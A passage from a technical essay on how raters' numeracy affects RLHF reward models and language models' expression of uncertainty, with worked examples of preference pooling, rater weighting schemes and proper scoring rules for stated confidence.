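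The task also made it unusually easy to benefit from a probability. Participants knew the exact costs and saw the outcome after each of 60 similar decisions. A woman deciding what to do after a mammogram callback has neither advantage.

### When the less numerate rater is right

Suppose a tenant asks whether their landlord will return a deposit, and the model has no data on such cases. It could answer "There is a 94.6% chance that you will get it back" or "You will probably get it back, but it depends on the condition of the flat." A more numerate rater might be impressed by the figure, much as more numerate people in an earlier experiment were impressed by a $9 prize next to a 5-cent loss. A less numerate rater might choose the second answer only because the figure means little to them.

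If tenants in this position get their deposit back 60% of the time, the less numerate rater has chosen the better answer. A reader who trusts the figure will be off by almost 35 percentage points, while one who takes "probably" to mean 70%, the average reading of "probable" in surveys, will be off by 10. Their Brier scores would be 0.36 and 0.25 respectively (lower is better). A correction that gave this rater's choice less weight would make the reward model worse.

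Models do produce misleading numbers of this kind. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it used a numeric scale. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration generally got worse when models had to give an exact probability, such as 0.95, instead of choosing a band. Decimals add to the problem because, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* explains, listeners treat round numbers as approximate and other numbers as precise.

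This fault comes from how particular models use numbers rather than from numbers themselves. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that a model trained to give numeric confidence did about as well as models trained to express it in words. Raters who are right to reject one model's percentages could therefore be wrong to reject those of its successor. If a developer keeps using the older preference data, the reward model may keep penalising numbers after they have become reliable.

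### Whether raters should resemble users

One argument for leaving less numerate raters' preferences alone is that a rater who rejects a percentage is giving accurate information about part of the audience. About a quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below in numeracy, and many of them will use language models. If only highly numerate people rate the answers, a model may learn to write for highly numerate readers.

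Bonner, Trevena and colleagues give this view some support in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*. They argue that the usefulness of a number depends on whether patients can work out what it means for them. If patients cannot, a category such as "high risk" may prompt action better, though Bonner and colleagues say this still needs evidence.

The main objection is that people often like what does not help them. Bonner and colleagues report that patients understand risks more accurately from numbers than from words, although some prefer words because they seem easier. Patients can also believe they are using a number when they are not. So a rater may find an answer easy to read and still misunderstand it.

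A representative pool would not guarantee that every kind of user got a suitable answer, either. Suppose 36% of raters preferred words, as in the patient surveys described earlier. With β = 0.1, ideal training would take a model that was equally likely to use words or numbers and make it about 270 times as likely to use numbers, so users would almost never see the form those raters preferred.

How far raters should resemble users depends on what they are judging. Users' preferences are most of what matters in a choice between a warm tone and a formal one. But if the correct chance of disease after a positive test is 7.5%, an answer of 80% is wrong even if many users believe it. Less numerate raters can show developers how to explain 7.5%, but their choices are no reason to say 80%. Bonner and colleagues recommend testing risk formats on the people who will use them, which would let less numerate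 people contribute as readers without judging which figure is right.

### How people use a model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

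The researchers then varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanations. Participants responded to the wording as intended. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and more discriminating.

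But their decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the same one as the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help people who had no better answer of their own. In everyday use they could look up the answer or ask an expert, so the experiment may understate the benefit of honest wording.

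*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared percentages with words directly. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw it with a label of high or low confidence, and some with a figure of 85% or 30%. Others saw it with source icons, with or without a sentence expressing confidence, or saw the answer alone.

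Initial trust was lowest with percentages, but only by 0.13 standard deviations compared with labels and 0.16 compared with source icons. It was not significantly different from trust when nothing was shown. The differences between formats disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Lower trust was not necessarily bad, since half the answers were wrong. The experiment also could not show whether an accurate percentage helps people, because the researchers gave correct and incorrect answers the same mix of high and low confidence.

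Warren and colleagues first interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages to labels. They compared the designs side by side, as raters do, and found the numbers more exact. But they disagreed about what the numbers meant. Some thought a confidence figure was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer. A rater could therefore prefer "85% confident" because of a misreading that would lead a user to check too little.

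Other studies suggest that displaying uncertainty can change how much people rely on AI without making them more selective. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

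Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found a similar split in an experiment on health information with 500 people. Detailed explanations of language models' risks reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with a brief disclaimer, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. The researchers measured knowledge of AI and enjoyment of analytical thinking, not numeracy. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they knew the topics, and Warren and colleagues collected demographic details. These studies therefore do not show whether less numerate users benefit less from a percentage. The road-salting experiments do compare people by numeracy, but they use weather forecasts instead of a model's confidence in its answers.

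### Number and word together

A model could give both a number and words, but how much this helps depends on what the words add. "Cancer is unlikely (about 7%)" gives the same probability twice. "About 7%, so most women in your position do not have cancer" explains what the number means for the reader. "About 7%, so go to the follow-up appointment" adds advice.

Repeating a numerical probability in words did not help Mandel and Irwin's readers, and Bonner and colleagues warn that it may make people overestimate a risk. Standard terms would at least make the pairings of words and numbers consistent. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) names five expressions that people interpret similarly enough to base a scale on: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". "Possible" looks like a poor choice, though, because *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports interpretations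 of it from 17% to 89%.

Words that interpret the number are easier to justify. Bonner and colleagues describe research in which labels such as "poor" and "excellent" led less numerate people to make more use of figures on the quality of care and rely less on their mood. But labels can also influence people too much. Calling a test result "abnormal" changed people's perception of risk and their intentions more than the numeric result did. A model that added "only" to "a 7% chance" could similarly reassure a patient more than the evidence justifies.

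An adviser needs to know the reader's circumstances as well as the probability. The road-salting advice was right because everyone faced the same costs. If the penalty had been $4,000 instead of $6,000, the break-even point would have been 25%, and salting at 20% would have wasted money. The probability lets readers check whether the advice fits their own case.

### Fitting the form to the reader

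Some institutions already express uncertainty differently to different audiences. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) give separate advice for the European Food Safety Authority's "entry", "informed" and "technical" audiences. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited and that some of their advice rests on judgment.

A language model could go further and adapt to each user. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* suggests matching hedges to the probabilities that the user associates with them. If a user takes "unlikely" to mean 40%, a model that wants to convey 7% would need a stronger phrase. It could learn how the user interprets hedges by asking them to put numbers on a few words.

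Guessing a user's numeracy would be riskier, because education and profession are weak guides to it among educated people, and a model that guessed wrong could leave out a figure the user could have used. Grounds sees no need to tailor forecasts to different groups, since probabilities harmed none of them and combining probabilities with advice worked well overall. A model could instead state the conclusion in plain words, then give the number, and explain the calculation only if asked.

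Training can teach a model to adapt to its reader only if the prompt contains information about that reader. If two people with different needs type the same question, the reward model must give each answer the same score for both of them. If one adds "please avoid percentages", the scores can differ. Raters would then need to judge whether the answer suits that person, even if they would prefer a different answer themselves.

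OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, treat expressing uncertainty as a way to benefit the user. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists it among the ways to limit the harm from a model's errors, along with giving users the information they need to make informed decisions. By that standard, an answer that raters like but that leads users to misjudge a risk is a poor one. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines, which OpenAI says users and developers can override. A hospital could therefore ask for natural frequencies in every answer about risk, and a patient could ask for no numbers.

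## Pooling raters of different skill, and weighting them by it

The fourth premise is that the raters' influence on a reward model carries through training into the language model's behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but we can calculate how large the effect could be.

In an invented example, two answers differ only in that one gives a probability as a number. The more numerate 30% of raters choose the numeric answer 70% of the time, and the other 70% choose it 40% of the time. Together they choose it in 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward 0.04 lower than the other answer's. If the larger group guessed at random instead, the numeric answer would win 56% of comparisons and its reward would be 0.24 higher than the other answer's.

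### From a split vote to a habit

The penalty that limits a model's drift in the last step of RLHF is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so researchers call this step KL-regularised training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the exact maximum:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Here π₀ is the earlier model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the quantity to maximise as

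β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best the model can do. Z(x) cancels out of the odds between two answers, which leaves the rule already applied to the mammogram answers, where the old odds are multiplied by e^(reward lead/β).

If the earlier model gave the numeric answer 20% of the time, its odds were 0.25. With β at 0.1 and a lead of −0.04, the odds fall to 0.25 × e^(−0.4), or about 0.17, so the new model gives the numeric answer about 14% of the time. The table compares this pool with two others.

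| Rater pool | Numeric answer chosen | Reward lead | Numeric answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All more numerate | 70% | +0.85 | 99.9% |
| 30% more numerate, 70% guessing | 56% | +0.24 | 74% |
| 30% more numerate, 70% leaning towards words | 49% | −0.04 | 14% |

Guessing pulls the pooled rate towards 50% but never past it, so noise weakens the more numerate raters' preference without reversing it. A bias among the less numerate raters can reverse it. In this example, each less numerate rater leans towards words half as strongly as each more numerate rater leans towards numbers, so the pooled preference reverses once the less numerate make up more than two thirds of the pool. Collecting more labels averages out noise, but it only makes a biased result more certain.

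When preferences are split almost evenly, sampling error can also change the result a lot. In a sample of 1,000 comparisons with a true rate of 49%, the observed rate could easily fall between 46% and 52%. After training with β = 0.1, the model would give numeric answers between 5% and 37% of the time, depending on the observed rate.

With a stronger penalty, β = 1, the two mixed pools would produce numeric answers 24% and 19% of the time, close to the original 20%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that with no penalty, even a 51% majority would decide every answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes that PPO and similar algorithms optimise only approximations of this objective.

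The result depends as much on how often the earlier model gave numbers as on the raters' votes. If it had given them only 1% of the time, the pool with guessers would raise that to 10%, not 74%. Such lopsided starting points are common. When Xiao and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write two answers to the same prompt, it usually assigned nearly all the probability to one of them, even where the reward model's preference was moderate.

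They propose a different penalty, which depends only on the new model's probabilities. If training reached the exact maximum of its objective, the model's answers would split in the same proportions as the choices the reward model predicts, so models trained on the two mixed pools would give numeric answers 49% and 56% of the time. In a test on Llama 2 with β = 1, this penalty reduced the mismatch between the model and its reward model by 29%. Matching the raters is reasonable for questions of taste, but for questions of fact it would preserve their errors. If 60% of raters wrongly thought that a positive test meant an 80% chance of disease, the model would give that answer 60% of the time.

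### When differences between raters are hidden

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's numeracy fits this definition. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

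The Borda count gives the pooled vote when there are two answers, but with three it can overturn the result of a direct comparison. This happens in the invented example if we add an unhelpful answer and assume that the less numerate 70% of raters guess whenever either answer in a pair contains a number. The numeric answer then beats the verbal one 56% of the time. It beats the unhelpful one 65% of the time, because the more numerate raters always prefer it and the others guess, so its average is 60.5%. Everyone prefers the verbal answer to the unhelpful one, so the verbal answer averages (44% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 72% and gets the higher reward, even though it loses to the numeric one.

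Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters if the noise in the ratings is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. Raters who understand words but guess about percentages break that condition, so their noise can distort the ranking.

Comparisons also leave out how much a rater cares. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and slightly prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave that information out, which greatly harms the few who need it. A chatbot could learn to leave out probabilities in the same way. If a probability is a small nuisance to 70% of readers (−1 on some scale) and very useful to 30% (+10), its average value is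 +2.3, but 70% of comparisons favor leaving it out. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

Developers can detect hidden differences in the standards raters apply. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. For the HH-RLHF dataset, this share was 0.89 when raters had judged helpfulness and 0.77 when they had judged harmlessness. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two sets without labelling them. A developer could run the same check on pairs of answers that differ in their use of numbers. A low share would show that raters were applying different standards, but not that numeracy was the reason.

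The researchers also tried scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. One reward model then scored harmful answers above safe ones in 13% of test cases, down from 32%. But training a language model this way could lead it to avoid stating probabilities, because numeric answers will have the widest ranges if raters of different numeracy disagree about them.

### Weights from a numeracy test or known answers

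Rater-skill weighting gives some raters' judgments more influence in training because they score higher on a measure of skill. The developer multiplies each comparison's penalty by the weight w of the rater who made it, and trains the reward model to minimise

−Σ w · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the invented pool, giving the more numerate group triple weight raises the numeric answer's share from 49% to

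(0.7 × 40% + 3 × 0.3 × 70%) ÷ (0.7 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 57%

With β = 0.1 and the same starting rate, the model would then give numbers 80% of the time instead of 14%. Any weight above about 1.2 would favour numbers, so a small and somewhat arbitrary choice of weight could determine what the model does.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. By a standard formula, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², 1,000 labels with these weights are equivalent to about 750 equally weighted ones. Dropping the less numerate raters entirely would leave 300 labels.

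A numeracy test is the most direct source of weights. Its main advantage is that the scores do not depend on the ratings, so a mistake that most raters share cannot distort them. But short tests sort individuals unreliably. If the test put 20% of each group in the wrong category, triple weight would raise the share to only 53%. A test also measures whether raters can work out a probability, which isn't quite the same skill as judging someone else's answer.

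Known-answer items come closer to the task. These are pairs for which the developer already knows the better answer, such as "7.5%" against "80%" for the disease test, hidden among ordinary pairs. If raters make mistakes independently and either answer is equally likely to be right beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the ideal weight for a rater who is right with probability q:

w = ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2, which is enough to outvote two raters who are right 60% of the time and get 0.41 each.

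Estimating q takes many items, because a rater who is right 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 items. The items must also have one correct answer. We can use them to find raters who mistake 80% for the right figure, but not to decide whether "cancer is unlikely" is better or worse than "a 7% chance".

A cheaper check is to show raters the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats can expose raters whose answers are close to random, such as one in PRISM who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They would not expose a rater who rejects percentages every time, because that rater's answers are consistent.

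Repeats could, however, show how the 40% in the invented example arises. The less numerate raters might each choose the number at random 40% of the time, or 40% of them might always choose it and the rest never. In the second case, those who never choose it have a stable preference, and asking them to concentrate would not change it.

### Weights from agreement

Developers often have neither test scores nor known answers, so they judge raters by how often they agree with one another. The classic method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes that each item has a true label and estimates the labels and the raters' reliability together:

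1. Start with a guess at each true label, usually the majority vote.
2. For each rater, count how often they gave each label when the presumed truth was A, B or a tie. The result is a table called a confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, using the confusion matrices to decide how much each vote counts.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

The third step is an application of Bayes' rule:

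P(truth is t, given the votes) ∝ P(t) × Π P(rater's vote, given t)

Π means multiplying the raters' probabilities together, which assumes that they make mistakes independently. But people who neglect base rates tend to make the same mistake as each other, so the assumption fails. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, "80%", over "7.5%", a majority of five will choose it 68% of the time. Adding raters therefore makes the wrong label look more certain and makes the raters who chose correctly look unreliable.

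In the invented pool, weighting raters by agreement can reverse the more numerate raters' votes. Suppose the method treats the verbal answer as the truth because it won 51% of the votes. The less numerate raters agree with that answer 60% of the time and the more numerate 30%, so the formula gives them weights of +0.41 and −0.85. Because the second weight is negative, each time a more numerate rater chooses the numerical answer, the method counts it as strong evidence for the verbal one. The more numerate raters are only 30% of the pool, but they supply almost two thirds of the net evidence for the verbal answer, even though they usually prefer the numerical one.

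If the method had started by treating the numeric answer as the truth, the weights would have come out as −0.41 and +0.85. Both solutions fit the votes equally well. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, analyse this ambiguity for a method that learns a reward and a trust value for each rater at the same time:

P(rater k chooses A) = σ(α_k (r_A − r_B))

A positive α_k means the rater tends to follow the reward, a value near zero means they choose at random, and a negative value means they oppose it. Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions the same, so the data can't determine which version is right, and the method in effect treats the majority as right.

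Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters whose true preferences they knew. With three reliable raters and one who systematically chose the worse option, it found the right direction in all 200 runs. Replacing the opposing rater with one who chose at random did no harm. With one reliable rater and three who systematically chose the worse option, the method was wrong in every run, and the trust values swapped signs. These results match the invented pool, where guessing weakens a preference but a biased majority reverses it.

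In practice, a developer would usually estimate reliability from all of a rater's work. If numbers matter in only 5% of comparisons, and both groups agree with the consensus 75% of the time on everything else, their overall reliabilities are 73% and 74%. The weights are almost equal, and the numeric answer's share falls only from 49% to 48.5%. Weighting raters by their agreement across all topics would do little harm here, but it wouldn't correct for numeracy either. The reversal becomes a risk when a developer estimates reliability separately for quantitative questions.

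Majority voting can also lose the judgments of an informed minority on other subjects. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies hate speech labels, cites evidence that when the targets of the speech are a minority of the raters, modelling their ratings separately recovers information that a majority vote discards. It also recommends that members of targeted communities review content about those communities. The equivalent for probabilities would be to use a test to identify the more numerate raters before counting votes.

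### Experiments on filtering and weighting

The most relevant training experiment used agreement between raters to estimate their reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to two preference datasets in which several people had rated each pair. One, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, some of them experts in the subject. The other is the part of HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, that records disagreements between raters.

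The researchers used the estimated reliabilities to choose the preferred answer in each pair, and gave pairs more weight when reliable raters agreed on them. If the raters were equally reliable, a unanimous pair would count about 1.7 times as much as one with a three-to-two split. They then trained two small open models using three methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

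Compared with ordinary majority labels, the new labels and weights raised scores on two general benchmarks in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them significantly. With Llama 3 8B and one of the methods, for example, the win rate on a set of hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. It fell to 42.5% when the researchers kept the weighting by agreement but used majority labels, so most of the benefit came from estimating reliability. Dropping the pairs that raters felt least sure about gave a smaller gain, to 45.2%. Raters' own confidence could be an even worse guide when they judge probabilities, since less numerate people are more often confident in wrong judgments.

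Some of the improvement may have come from discarding disputed pairs. The method classified 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% under majority voting, and Huang and colleagues removed ties before training. Pairs on which more and less numerate raters disagree would be likely to be removed. The reward for using numbers would then depend on the remaining pairs, and the model might continue to express uncertainty as it did before training. General benchmarks would not reveal this, because they do not test how well a model expresses uncertainty.

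HelpSteer2 also does not identify its raters. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater, which they acknowledge adds noise to the estimates. To weight raters by numeracy, a developer would have to record who made each choice.

Another option is to record how raters split instead of choosing a winner. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained AI judges to predict the share of people who would prefer each answer. For one model, the average squared error of these predictions fell from 0.126 to 0.076. However, another AI model playing different characters stood in for the people, so the result is weak evidence about human raters. Such a judge would report the invented pool's preference as 49% instead of declaring words the winner. It would still reproduce the pool's bias unless the developer trained it to predict only the more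 numerate raters' choices.

Removing inconsistent raters changed 17 of 150 harm verdicts, or 11%, not the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues report. The prompts came from a dataset introduced in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts. In their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe drawing five raters at a time from the whole group, from its more consistent half and from its less consistent half. Compared with the whole group, the verdict changed for 17 prompts with only the more consistent half and for 11 with only the less consistent half. The published figure seems to add the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

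Even 11% is probably higher than a developer would see in ordinary data, because PluriHarms deliberately focuses on borderline requests, where a small change in the raters can alter the verdict.

Removing the less consistent raters also made the verdicts stricter, because the more consistent raters judged the prompts to be more harmful, by 13 points out of 100 on average. The stricter verdicts were not clearly more accurate. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied within a topic, relative to random selections of the same rater's scores. By this measure, a careful rater who distinguishes mild from serious requests on one topic could look inconsistent, while someone who scores every request on that topic 100 would look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters on this basis improves reward models.

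In the same study, education, age, income and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could not screen for consistency by hiring graduates. Numeracy was not measured, so its relation to consistency is unknown.

### Who else gains influence

Weighting by numeracy also gives more influence to groups that tend to be more numerate. If 60% of the more numerate raters in the invented pool had degrees, compared with 30% of the others, giving the more numerate raters triple weight would raise graduates' share of the influence from 39% to 47%. Graduates tend to come from better-off families, so the weights would also shift influence toward people from those families.

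The shift by nationality could be larger. If a developer recruited equal numbers of typical adults from Japan and Chile and dropped everyone at Level 1 or below on the OECD's numeracy scale (10% of the Japanese and 56% of the Chileans), the remaining pool would be 67% Japanese. The reward model would then give more weight to Japanese preferences about politeness, religion and everything else that raters judge.

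PluriHarms illustrates how weighting raters by skill could affect unrelated labels. More educated raters tended to consider requests less harmful, so weights that favoured them would make a model's safety standards slightly more permissive. The effect on any one label would usually be small, because the raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, but it would push many labels in the same direction.

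The strength of this objection depends partly on what ratings are for. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic treated raters as a source of evidence in its early data collection. It banned a few whose work was very poor but otherwise relied on varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd". Giving more weight to raters who understand the subject makes sense if ratings are evidence about which answer is correct, but numeracy is a poor reason to give someone more say if ratings are votes on how a model should behave.

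Most of this side effect would disappear if the weights applied only to quantitative questions. A developer would have to identify these by their answers, because a question can call for a probability without mentioning a number, as when a woman asks whether she has breast cancer. The weights could apply whenever at least one answer contains a probability, a range or a base rate, and all raters would count equally on other questions. The developer could also preserve the balance between countries by rescaling the weights so that each country's raters had the same total influence as before weighting.

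Movva and colleagues fitted reward predictions to individual raters but allowed only selected features to vary, so that someone could get paragraphs instead of bullet points without also getting answers that flattered their politics. A developer could similarly learn the reward for stating a probability from the more numerate raters alone, and the rewards for tone, length and everything else from the whole pool. Raters' reliability can also vary with the question. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Czempin and colleagues that estimates this variation and uses a set of trusted comparisons to choose between versions of the reward model. Trusted comparisons would help with quantitative questions, where agreement among raters is most likely to favour the wrong answer.

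The case for weighting raters by skill is stronger when two answers give different figures and one is wrong than when they differ only in whether they express uncertainty with a number or a word.

Weighting cannot make the pool more accurate than its best group. Suppose 30% of raters are more numerate and choose the correct answer, "7.5%", over "80%" in 70% of comparisons, while the others do so in 30%. The pool then chooses "7.5%" 42% of the time, and giving the more numerate raters triple weight raises this to 52.5%. But most people get base-rate problems wrong, including many who do well on numeracy tests. If the more numerate raters chose the correct answer only 45% of the time, any positive weights would give a pooled rate between 30% and 45%, and the reward model would still favour "80%".

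## Asking raters different questions, or scoring confidence against the truth

Even statisticians could not tell from a single answer whether a model is well calibrated. Suppose the model gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, and a rater finds that it is false. A perfectly calibrated model gets three in ten of its 70% claims wrong, so this could be one of them. A true claim would also be weak evidence, because it would be only 1.3 times as likely if the right figure were 90% rather than 70% (0.9 ÷ 0.7). Even 100 such claims would leave some doubt, because a calibrated model could easily get anywhere from 61 to 79 of them right.

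A rater can sometimes check a probability against other evidence. For example, anyone who does the calculation can see that the answer to the disease-test question is 7.5%, not 80%. But when a model says it is 70% sure of its own answer, the rater has no published rate to compare that figure with.

Telling raters whether a claim turned out true would not help if they still had to choose between two answers. If a claim is true 70% of the time, raters judging by hindsight would prefer an answer that calls it certain over one that gives it a 70% chance whenever the claim turned out true. They would therefore choose the certain answer 70% of the time, and its reward would be higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. Their choices show which answer came closer to the truth but not by how much, so an answer that is certain and wrong is penalized no more than one that is slightly off.

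### Instructions and training

Instructions can make raters more or less favourable to hedges in general, as OpenAI's request for "epistemic humility" apparently did. Getting raters to reward hedges only on doubtful claims is harder, because they would have to know which claims are doubtful.

Evidence that training improves people's judgment of probabilities is encouraging but indirect. In one experiment cited by Silverstein and colleagues, raising online participants' numeracy made their risk judgments more consistent, though consistent judgments can still be wrong. In the trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, people who learned after each round whether they had been right made good use of an AI agent's hedges. Neither experiment had people choose between finished answers, and no study appears to have trained raters in probability and then measured their choices.

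A short course could teach raters to use natural frequencies and give them feedback on practice questions with known answers. The final test would need new questions, since raters might remember the answers to old ones. Even a partial improvement could help. In the earlier example of an evenly mixed pool, more numerate raters chose the correct answer, 7.5%, over 80% in 70% of comparisons, and less numerate raters did so in 30%, so the correct answer had no lead. If training raised the less numerate raters' rate to 50%, the correct answer would win 60% of the time and lead by about 0.41. Unlike weighting, training would not reduce any rater's influence.

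### Marking correctness separately

Developers could also ask raters only whether an answer is correct, and score its confidence separately. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) includes a small test of how well raters judge correctness alone. Nine people used reference answers to mark responses to factual questions as right or wrong. Three saw 100 plain responses, three saw the same responses with confident phrases added, and three saw them with hedges added. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively.

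With so few people, the test could have missed a penalty of a few points. Still, the result differs sharply from that of the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Those workers had to look up the facts themselves and also rated other qualities. Hedges may have made no difference here because raters had a reference answer or because they were asked a narrower question.

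A developer could go further and hide the model's stated confidence from raters, so that those who dislike percentages could not penalise the model for expressing its confidence as one. The rater would mark the claim right or wrong, and software would compare that mark with the model's stated 70%. Numeracy would still matter when the claim is itself a number, such as the 7.5% chance of disease, unless the rater had an answer key.

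### Scoring the reader's forecast

Another option is to measure what an answer leads its reader to believe. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. The model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then gets a related question and uses the paragraph to divide 100% among the possible answers. The paragraph's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. The score is −0.22 if that probability was 80%, −1.61 if it was 20%, and −4.61 if it was 1%.

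The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

1. They sampled many answers to the same request and had another model merge them into one paragraph, with each claim's confidence based on how often it appeared. Llama learned to write paragraphs like these.
2. They used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs that led to good forecasts. To avoid paying for human forecasts, they trained two models to stand in for the reader. One listed the possible answers found in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability.

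Human readers took part only in the final evaluation and were told to ignore what they already knew. Their forecasts were better calibrated, and about as accurate, when they read this model's paragraphs instead of those from a model trained only to be factually accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement in calibration carried over to scientific questions and short biographies.

Calibration in this sense depends on who is reading. The simulated reader learned to turn phrases such as "75% confidence" into forecasts, while Dieckmann's less numerate readers hardly responded to a stated probability when a story came with it. A paragraph that is calibrated for the simulated reader could therefore mislead less numerate people. If a developer used their forecasts in training, the reward would favour whatever wording got the probability across to them. The model would then learn how to explain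 a risk to people who struggle with percentages, whereas training on the same people's ordinary comparisons might teach it to leave the risk out.

### What a proper scoring rule does

Developers can also score the model's stated confidence against the truth instead of having readers or raters judge it. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). The table gives the penalties for a claim that is true 70% of the time.

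| Stated confidence | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

If p is the true probability and q the stated one, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The speaker cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Saying 100% gives the smaller penalty in 70% of individual cases, so raters who judged by hindsight would prefer it. Training on the score also counts the large penalties in the other 30%. It does not require checking whether any particular 70% was justified, because the algorithm averages over thousands of questions.

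### Adding the score to the reward

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Like benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, this encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q after each answer, and subtract a Brier penalty:

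reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model reports its true chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its probability honestly.

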